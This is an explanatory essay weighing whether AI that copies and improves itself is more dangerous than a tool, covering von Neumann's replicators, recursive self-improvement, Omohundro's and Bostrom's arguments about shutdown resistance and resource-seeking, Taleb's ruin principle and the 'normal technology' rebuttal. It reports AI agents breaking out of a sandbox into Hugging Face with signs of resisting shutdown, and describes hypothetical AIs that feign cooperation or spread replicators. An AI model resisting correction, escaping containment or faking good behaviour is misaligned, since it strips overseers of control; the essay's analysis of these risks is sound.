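# Whether AI that can copy and improve itself is more dangerous than a tool that can do neither

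## What it means for a machine to copy or improve itself

Most machines can neither copy nor improve themselves. An aircraft with a design fault, for example, cannot build more aircraft with the same fault, and engineers have to correct the design, which takes months or years. An artificial intelligence (AI) model could in principle do both. It is a computer file that anyone who holds it can duplicate in minutes, and AI companies already use their models to write much of the software used to build the next ones.

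Researchers disagree sharply about whether the ability to copy and improve itself makes AI more dangerous than a *tool*, meaning a system that acts only when people use it and can do neither. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "copy itself", "improve itself" and "more dangerous" can each mean several things.

### Self-replication

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself without a person doing the copying, and that copy can make further copies. A photocopied sheet of paper does not qualify because, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the machinery that copies the sheet is outside it.

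In lectures given in 1949 and published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He started from the puzzle that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, while machine tools are more complicated than what they make. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it and rules for building it, so it should be more complicated than its product.

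Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts such as girders, switches and muscles. It has three components and a coded description:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X out of loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The control unit, C, runs B, then A, then attaches the spare description to the new machine and cuts both loose.

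When this machine is given its own description, φ(A + B + C), it builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of the description, so the new machine can reproduce in turn. None of the three components can reproduce alone. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, so the description never has to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann also let the machine carry an extra component, D, which does some other job. A random error in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring with an altered D, and they pass the alteration on. An error in the part that covers A, B or C usually produces sterile offspring. He included heritable change in his definition of self-reproduction partly because growing crystals would otherwise qualify. He also suspected that machines with fewer than some number of parts can only make simpler machines, while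 those with more can make equally or more complex ones. He thought the number was probably in the millions but admitted he had no good estimate.

How fast a replicator spreads depends on its reproduction number, R (the average number of new working copies each copy produces), and its generation time (how long one round of copying takes). If R is 2 and the generation time is one day, a single original leads to about a thousand new copies on the tenth day (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If R is 0.9, the chain dies out after about nine copies on average. Stopping the spread therefore requires bringing R below 1 and keeping it there, which can be done without catching every copy.

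### Self-improvement

Self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself, or the system that succeeds it, more capable. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code every time they spread so that scanners fail to recognise them, but this is not self-improvement, because the new code makes them no more capable. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation is not improving itself either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares this with a thermostat, which responds to the temperature while its control rule stays fixed.

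"More capable" also has to be measured somehow. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a version as better only according to some evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. If the evaluator is poor, the system gets better at scoring well without necessarily becoming more capable.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement in which each gain makes the next round of improvement better or faster, with or without people in the loop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a compact way to see what this adds. They write one round of improvement as

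X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the good ones. X can get better round after round while I stays exactly the same. A model might solve more mathematics problems each week and be no better at working out how to improve a model. The process becomes recursive only when the gains reach I.

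The fear of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The term refers to a large AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not guarantee one, since each gain may help the next round only a little. Economists and forecasters analyze this using the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research effort available, but the next doubling of the cumulative total also takes twice as much effort. At r = 1 these effects cancel and progress keeps a steady pace. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

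Copying and improving are separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. A classic computer worm, a program that spreads across a network from one machine to the next, copies itself very well but never improves. Every copy exploits the same security hole, so a patch for that hole works against all of them. A model that helps a company build a stronger model contributes to its successor without ever launching a copy of itself.

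| System | Copies itself? | Improves itself? | Where a fault can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | No | No | In one aircraft, or in every aircraft of that type until engineers change the design |
| A classic computer worm | Yes | No | In every copy, unchanged |
| An AI model that a company uses to build its successor | No | Yes | In the successor, if the developers miss it |
| An AI system that sets up its own copies and builds better versions | Yes | Yes | In copies and successors alike, perhaps in altered form |

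The system in the last row is still hypothetical, but researchers have tested parts of it, including whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers.

### What there is to copy

A trained AI model consists of *weights*, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download (these are called *open-weight models*), while others guard the weights as their main trade secret.

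Weights do nothing by themselves. To use a computer or carry out a long task, a model needs a *harness*, the surrounding software that passes it instructions, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions it picks. The industry calls a model and its harness together an *agent*. Both need *compute*, the hardware and processing time used to train, test and run AI. The most capable models need several specialised chips to run and far more to train.

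A self-replicating AI would have to obtain its own weights, move them to another computer with suitable chips, install a harness there, start the system, and keep it running. In von Neumann's terms, the copier is trivial because computers duplicate files easily, and the constructor is the hard part. He assumed that spare parts would be freely available, but AI chips are owned and password-protected, and someone has to pay for them and their electricity.

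When people supply the hardware, one trained model can run as many instances at once. Ordinary use reads the weights without changing them, so a thousand machines can load identical files and work on a thousand different jobs. Companies serve their customers this way. It isn't self-replication, because people decide how many instances to start. But new instances don't need to repeat the training, whereas each new human expert must be trained. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting copies. Every instance still uses memory, energy and maintenance, coordination among them may be unreliable, and their mistakes may not be independent. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises a related objection to using swarms of agents to drive research. The agents are all instances of the same training, and an improvement loop needs some variety in its inputs.

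### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

**A program rewriting its own files**  
A harness is code and text, so an agent can edit its own harness as it would any other software. Researchers now often have agents do this. *递归自我改进* (2026), a review of the field on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an agent system, ELITE, whose score on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering test, rose from 60.0% to 85.6% with no change to the underlying model.

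Editing the weights is much newer. Developers normally change them through training, in which an algorithm calculates small adjustments to all the weights together that would have produced better answers. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited its weights itself. It received those weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. It then looked for the source of its errors, edited the weights it identified as the cause, tested the edits on practice problems and submitted only those that worked. Over eight consecutive sessions, its accuracy rose and never fell. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing, restoring more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks it had never seen. 虎嗅网 reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and says that smaller models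 gained nothing from the method or got worse. The model did literally improve itself, but the gain was modest, came from a single line of experiments and still depended on grades for its answers.

**A model building a new model.** The old model can stay unchanged while the system produces a new set of weights. To do this unaided, an AI system would have to choose the data, design the training, run it on many chips and judge the result. As far as the public record shows, no system did all of this in late 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." According to the essay, the main gap is in judging which problems matter and which results to trust. A review by 虎嗅网, which runs to 21 November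 2026, likewise found that no system yet carried out the whole process by itself.

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Models produce training data for other models, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model's proposals with automated testing, has improved components used in AI training. Sienicki and Sienicki accept these results but deny that they amount to open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI), which would require successive systems to keep improving their general capabilities through repeated research and redesign.

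AI already does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code and people set the direction and review the results. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) is. Here it would have to be an odd one that includes a firm, its staff, its chips and successive models. But the definition of RSI doesn't require a lone machine. If each generation of models lets the company build the next one faster, the process is recursive even though people are involved. It is harder to establish whether this speedup is happening than whether AI is doing the work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents in use for tasks from machine-learning engineering to writing papers, but rates their effect on the efficiency of frontier AI research as unclear.

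Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the published work falls between full human control and none, with an automatic test scoring each change and people auditing the outcomes and deciding what to deploy. They also caution that outsiders know only what the leading companies choose to publish about the most advanced practice, so the literature may be behind what those companies are doing.

### What "greater risk" can mean

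"More dangerous" most plainly means a higher chance of harm, but it can also mean a worse worst case. The two are easy to confuse because people often multiply them into a single figure, the expected harm. A one-in-ten yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million both come to ten expected deaths a year, but hardly anyone would regulate them the same way. Someone can believe that AI will cause fewer deaths than cars in almost any given year and still consider it the more dangerous technology.

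It also matters whether failures are independent or linked. Suppose a thousand machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten will break down each year, and forty in one year would be extremely unlikely. If they all share one hidden flaw that makes either all of them fail or none, the average is still ten a year, but on average 99 years in 100 have no failures and in the other year all thousand machines fail. Aircraft failures aren't wholly independent either, because planes of the same type share any design flaw, which is why regulators sometimes ground whole fleets. Instances of one AI model share far more than a design, because all their weights are identical.

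The danger also depends on whether people can undo the harm. A fleet can be grounded and kept out of use, but no developer can recall a published file of weights, which may sit on thousands of private computers. The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on distinguishing severe disasters from permanent ones, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human influence over the future. An argument that a disaster would be permanent has to explain both why it would happen and why recovery would fail.

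Self-replication mainly makes failures more linked and harder to reverse, because copies share the same flaws and someone has to find every copy. Self-improvement has more effect on how bad the worst case could be. It also affects the chance of harm, since safety test results for one version may not hold for the next. Neither property is necessary or sufficient for a catastrophe.

Some people see a new kind of danger in AI that can copy and improve itself, because it could stay ahead of every human attempt to correct it, which no ordinary tool can do. Others see AI as an ordinary technology, with feedback loops slow and limited enough for people to manage it as they have managed other powerful inventions. A third group thinks the comparison is misleading, because tools that can do neither can be just as dangerous.

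## The case that copying and self-improvement create a new kind of danger

People who see a new kind of danger in AI rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their own writings, and in its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. A machine that is better than people at designing AI can design a better machine, which can do the same in turn, so machine abilities could pull far ahead of human ones.
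2. A machine that copies itself can do harm out of all proportion to the accident or attack that released it.
3. Systems with very different goals would have reasons to stay running, gather resources, make copies and improve themselves, whether or not anyone asked them to.
4. High intelligence does not bring humane goals with it, and people might be unable to correct a system that had the wrong ones.
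5. A loss that spreads everywhere and that nobody can undo is worse in kind than any number of separate, limited losses, so even a small chance of it deserves special weight.

If all five claims are true, an AI system that can copy and improve itself differs from an aircraft in the kind of danger it poses, not only in the amount. The argument doesn't assume that the system is conscious or malicious.

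### The last invention

The first premise comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good (1962) had earlier imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

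The argument depends heavily on the definition. Nobody designs a modern chip or AI model alone, so a machine could outperform any single engineer and still fall short of the thousands who work on one together. Good also didn't show that each step of self-improvement would be large or quick.

Good was hopeful, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ..." (quoted in Scribner (2026), *What "RSI" means*). Most of the later worry is about that condition. Good also thought the machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

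Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's idea into a warning. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he compared AI research with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Nothing dramatic happened for weeks, until the pile was large enough that each fission set off an average of about 1.0006 more, and the reaction began to double every couple of minutes. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement, progress could accelerate in the same way after years of looking slow. The analogy shows that such a threshold is possible but not that AI has one, because researchers may run out of easy improvements, while a reactor doesn't run out of easy fissions.

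Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a simpler reason to expect acceleration. He argues in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun replies that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next without setting off runaway improvement.

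By 2025 Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A large part of their case is that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a first failure to control a superintelligence.

Someone can share much of this fear without believing in recursive self-improvement. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, assumes that an AI starts out close to the best it can ever be and has no exotic technology. It argues that the AI's speed, memory and skill at planning could still make disasters plausible. The essay gives the AI an openly hostile goal, so it examines what such a system could do but not why it would do it. If the essay is right, recursive self-improvement would make a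 disaster faster and larger but isn't needed to cause one.

### Why a replicator differs from a bomb

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known statement of the second premise in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He compared robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots of molecular size) with twentieth-century nuclear weapons. He wrote that a bomb "is blown up only once," whereas one robot can become many.

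A bomb makes no copies of itself, so its explosive power and its target limit the damage. The damage from a replicator depends mostly on how fast it spreads and how soon somebody stops it, and hardly at all on how many got out at the start. If each copy makes two more, a release of ten originals reaches any given total only a little more than three generations sooner than a release of one.

Joy also argued that more people would be able to cause an accident. Nuclear weapons required rare materials, protected information and large facilities. He expected the new technologies to require mainly knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. He noted that companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb.

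AI fits this description only in part. Training a leading model takes an industrial quantity of chips, which makes it more like a bomb programme than a garage laboratory, but copying the finished model takes almost no resources. Joy saw the same imbalance in biological weapons, which he thought the United States gave up unilaterally because they were very hard to create but easy for others to duplicate once created.

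Joy's view of software fits the argument less well. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks and considered replication there a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. He reserved his alarm for replicators that act on the physical world. By that distinction, an AI that only copies itself from server to server would be a lesser danger. The distinction has weakened since 2000, because hospitals, banks and power grids now depend on networks and an AI agent can write to people, pay them and give them instructions, but it has not disappeared. The technology investor Elad Gil puts the real threshold at advanced robotics. Before that point, he argues, an AI that killed everyone would also lose the people it depends on to act in the physical world, and people could still shut down every data centre, though that would do terrible harm. Gil calls dangers of this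 sort "technology level" risk, which humanity survives, and reserves "species level" risk for self-copying, self-improving AI that also controls machines in the physical world.

Gil adds an argument from natural selection. Among AI systems that copy themselves, those best at acquiring chips and electricity would leave the most copies, whatever their designers intended. Scribner reports the same worry among experts in 2026. But selection needs variation, which von Neumann's imaginary machines got from copying errors. Selection would have almost no effect on a population of exact AI copies unless the systems also changed themselves or people released many different versions. The need for variation is the best reason for treating the two abilities as more dangerous together than apart. A patch that stops every copy of an unchanging worm might miss some members of a varied population.

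### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to explain why an AI system would copy itself if nobody had told it to, which Good and Joy don't do. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example in a lecture from the same year, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot.

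Suppose the robot chooses whatever actions will lead to the most good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so any plan that allows this scores badly. More hardware would improve its play, so acquiring hardware scores well, even if the hardware belongs to someone else. Copies on other computers could keep playing if someone destroyed the original. A more efficient algorithm would improve every future game, so rewriting its own code scores very well. Omohundro thought the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even if it had no fear of death or dislike of people.

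He expected such systems to protect their goals too. An AI that values books would do very badly by its current standards if someone changed its goal to burning them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This makes mistakes harder to fix, because a system with a bad goal would have a strong reason to resist people who tried to correct it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he proposed two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact,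 greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom observes that a software agent need not value any particular machine or body, because an exact copy with the same goal would serve equally well. Switching off one computer might therefore do little to stop it. Giving the agent a modest goal doesn't remove the problem. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as no other action served its goal better. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent's goals are good, since it might cooperate with people only while doing so served those goals.

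People who cite Bostrom's paper usually leave out some of its qualifications. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, improvement takes time and effort, and expansion may not be worthwhile when rivals are of similar strength. Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on becoming more intelligent in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. That case matters most for the fear of an intelligence explosion, but it is much narrower than "almost any AI".

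The usual objection is that real programs don't have goals of this kind. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, which can't plan to protect their power cable because they search only among moves, and no move represents the cable. Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown and plan around it.

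Today's AI agents are much closer to that than any chess program. A harness can give a model access to files, accounts and the computer it runs on. Scribner reports that researchers saw signs of resistance to shutdown or modification in AI agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is less clear that such agents have stable, long-term goals. Developers train them to complete tasks, most of which end within hours or days, and nobody writes an explicit goal into them as Omohundro and Bostrom imagined.

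Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If they locked the system out of its own code, it would try to get around the lock. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a second agent to do the forbidden work. This argument assumes that the system is clever enough to get past the barrier and that its goal gives it enough reason to try. He also defined a drive, in a phrase that Bostrom quotes, as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for the possibility that designers could counteract it.

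### Losses that nobody can average out

The fifth premise is meant to show why even a small chance of disaster should weigh heavily. Its fullest defence comes from the probability theorist Nassim Taleb. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads and ends in "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, but when an action risks ruin, they want whoever proposes it to show that it is safe.

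In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a crash that kills 150 people. The fleet will have one crash a year on average, and the total over a century will usually fall between 80 and 120. The worst single year will most likely have four crashes. The chance that all 10,000 aircraft crash in the same year is one in a number with 40,000 zeros. An insurer can therefore charge every airline its share of the average plus a margin, and be almost certain of being able to pay the claims.

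If a single system has a chance p each year of killing all eight billion people, and otherwise does no harm, the chance of getting through a century without disaster is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| | Expected deaths a year | Worst case | Chance that humanity survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of 10,000 aircraft | 150 | Most likely about 600 deaths in the worst year of the century | Practically 100% |
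| System with a yearly chance of 1 in 53 million | 150 | Everyone | 99.9998% |
| System with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Everyone | 99.0% |
| System with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | Everyone | 90.5% |

At 1 in 53 million, the system has the same expected deaths as the fleet. Its safety record would look far better, since it would almost certainly go the century without killing anyone. An insurer could learn almost nothing about the risk from that record, and after a disaster nobody would be alive to file or pay a claim. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had grown more dependent on one another during years of calm, and people who relied on data from those years missed the danger.

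If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths are already more than 5,000 times the fleet's. That is enough reason to reject such a system unless its benefits are enormous, without any special principle about ruin. The principle makes a difference only when the chance is so small that the expected loss looks tolerable.

Taleb and colleagues go further than the table. They treat ruin as an infinite harm because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. They also warn that someone who keeps accepting a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually. This is true if the chance stays the same, though it can take a long time. At 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. If the chance falls quickly enough, ruin is no longer nearly certain. A danger that begins at 1 in 1,000 a year and shrinks by a tenth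 every year adds up to only about 1% over all future time.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss creates another difficulty. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine. If there is even a slight chance that he was right, because advanced AI might prevent some other catastrophe, then refusing to build it also has an infinite expected loss. The two choices can then be compared only by which makes ruin less likely, and that requires the probability estimates that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

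Taleb and colleagues set aside dangers that are practically impossible, then ask whether a harm could spread through a connected system before they ask how likely it is. By this test, nuclear power in small amounts is a manageable local risk, although accidents may be terrible. Genetically modified crops fail because they can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. In 2014 such crops already made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. No ruin had followed by 2026, but they reject such evidence in advance because the first real evidence of ruin would arrive too late. They are right about ruin, but their reasoning also means that almost no evidence could ever show that a technology that spreads by itself is safe, and self-copying AI would fail the test as soon as somebody built it.

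A weaker version of the premise is easier to accept. Losing everyone is worse than ten separate disasters that each kill a tenth of humanity, because survivors can rebuild. And because a disaster that kills everyone can happen only once, the fact that it hasn't happened yet is poor evidence about how likely it is.

### The grey goo precedent

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. In a passage that Joy quotes at length, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This earlier warning about runaway machines became known as the "grey goo" problem. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and he considered the danger greater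 than Drexler had.

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, concluded that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that replicate freely. Factories that can't reproduce themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that he should have described the technology from the start as a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. He still held that physics permits runaway replicators and that it had been right to raise the danger in 1986. But he now called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" from the chief danger, which was how people would choose to use powerful technology.

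Drexler's answer works because a free replicator has to do several hard things at once. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, cites an analysis listing five capabilities that grey goo would need in one small package. It would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own instructions and the means of reading them, break down whatever materials it found, and build new machines from the results. If it lacked any one of these, the runaway replication would stop. A factory can do the useful part, building, while people supply the rest.

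Designers could treat AI copying in much the same way. A model that answers letters or writes software doesn't need access to its own weights, or passwords and money for renting computers, because people start its instances. Developers would lose little by removing a model's ability to copy itself, at least if its weights stay private. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can restore that ability.

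Self-improvement is much harder to remove, because it is a large part of what AI companies want. Drexler's safe factory was also the cheaper and better one, but a company that kept its models away from AI research would give up the faster progress its competitors hope for. The precedent is therefore more reassuring about copying than about self-improvement.

It also offers limited reassurance, because nobody has built either the assemblers or the desktop factories, so the absence of grey goo doesn't show whether Drexler's safer design would have worked. His argument further assumes that people choose the design. In a 2022 scenario that Nintil quotes, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins, persuades somebody to mix the products, and ends up with solar-powered artificial bacteria that spread around the world. An AI with its own reasons for wanting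 replicators that spread freely wouldn't choose factories just because they made more business sense.

### Which premises evidence can settle

Researchers can test whether AI systems can set up working copies on other people's computers, and whether defenders can find and remove them. They can measure whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier. They can also look for models that resist shutdown or gather resources without instructions, but Bostrom's point about cooperation implies that behaving well in a test doesn't prove a model will behave well elsewhere.

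The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Even if it is true, the danger depends on how often developers' training methods produce capable systems with bad goals, which is a factual question. Scribner reports a relevant finding, that some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data, so a fault might last longer than the model in which it began.

People can disagree about how much a tiny chance of ruin should count against large and likely benefits, and no experiment can settle the question because it is a judgement about values. But they can still agree about AI. If the yearly chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths alone are enough to justify drastic precautions. Their disagreement matters only if the real chance is many thousands of times smaller.

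## The case that AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary risks

Most sceptics deny that copying and self-improvement create even a small chance of ruin, because they expect AI to improve gradually, spread slowly and go on depending on people. Few argue that such a chance would be acceptable. Sceptics still think AI is important, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gave this position its usual name, compare it with electricity.

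### Jet engines before there were jets

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he argues that Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a slightly faulty superintelligence takes over as soon as somebody turns it on, assumes foolish engineers. He compares them to somebody in 1960 who plans to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without any tests, and hope that it doesn't blow up. Real airliners became safe through decades of careful adjustment. He adds that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but building a reliable one takes expertise. A long list of imagined AI disasters is therefore poor evidence that engineers can't prevent them.

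LeCun has also compared worrying about superhuman AI today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, in a remark quoted in the forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. On this view, people can do little to make a machine safe before they have a design to work on. He expects mistakes with AI to hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but not to wipe out humanity.

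He rejects the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and gives the example of orangutans, which are clever but have no such wish. This is a fair answer to people who fear an ambitious machine, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being switched off only because it can't play chess while it is off.

The jet comparison works if every failure leaves people able to correct the design. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind safe flying killed thousands of passengers. Aviation continued after those crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive a comparable failure of a superintelligence. LeCun needs a reason to think early failures will be small, and his main one is that progress will be gradual. Testing an AI model may also reveal little about the successor it helps to build, whereas a jet engine keeps the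 design its engineers tested.

LeCun kept to his view through 2026, when AI agents caused several security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that were supposed to contain them. He may well be right about the cause, but most accidents are preventable in hindsight. His comparison also implies that such incidents should become rarer as developers learn.

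In Seoul that October, Yann LeCun said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said today's AI mostly replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters a great deal for whether AI can improve itself, because much of AI research consists of writing software.

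### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument that doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. They distinguish *invention* (new methods and capabilities) from *innovation* (the products companies build with them) and *diffusion* (the spread of those products through society). Diffusion starts with early adopters and ends only when organisations, habits and laws have adapted. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation. Individuals then start making simple apps with it, and eventually people might have software tailored to each of them.

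Every stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the cars further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because developers could not let thousands of unsafe cars learn by crashing on real roads.

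"AI as Normal Technology" argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, which gives institutions many chances to step in. On this view, self-improvement would change little, because a model might redesign its own software but can't redesign a hospital's procedures or a regulator's approval process in the same way. The paper also argues that people can control AI systems without first giving them good values, and that this isn't particularly hard.

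AI as Normal Technology concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. A later talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, recommends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. The framework's proponents are confident that self-improvement wouldn't overturn it, but they also name self-improvement as a likely way for it to fail.

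The AI Futures Project, which wrote a scenario of very rapid progress called *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users set the pace, not hospitals. It argues that the users who matter most for self-improvement are the AI companies themselves, which have few regulations to satisfy, know how to use the models, and adopt new ones at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no one moment of breakthrough. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that a continuous process can still be very fast.

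The two camps disagree about how quickly AI was spreading in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Their critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The questions probably covered different things, so both numbers are weak evidence of how fast AI was spreading.

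The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for the claim that risk begins with deployment. The agents were supposed to be in a sandbox, and the harm reached another company even though no hospital, bank or government had adopted them. If a company's internal use of its own agents counts as deployment, then deployment can follow development within hours, without the long delay that was supposed to protect everyone.

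In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that attackers can also cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They say their argument about misuse has always rested instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to feel safe from an AI system that copies itself.

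Slow change could still be extraordinary. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But she thinks AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed Good's premise that intelligence is something inside a machine that the machine can increase. Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a situation and depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact don't invent language or science, and most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve a famous problem.

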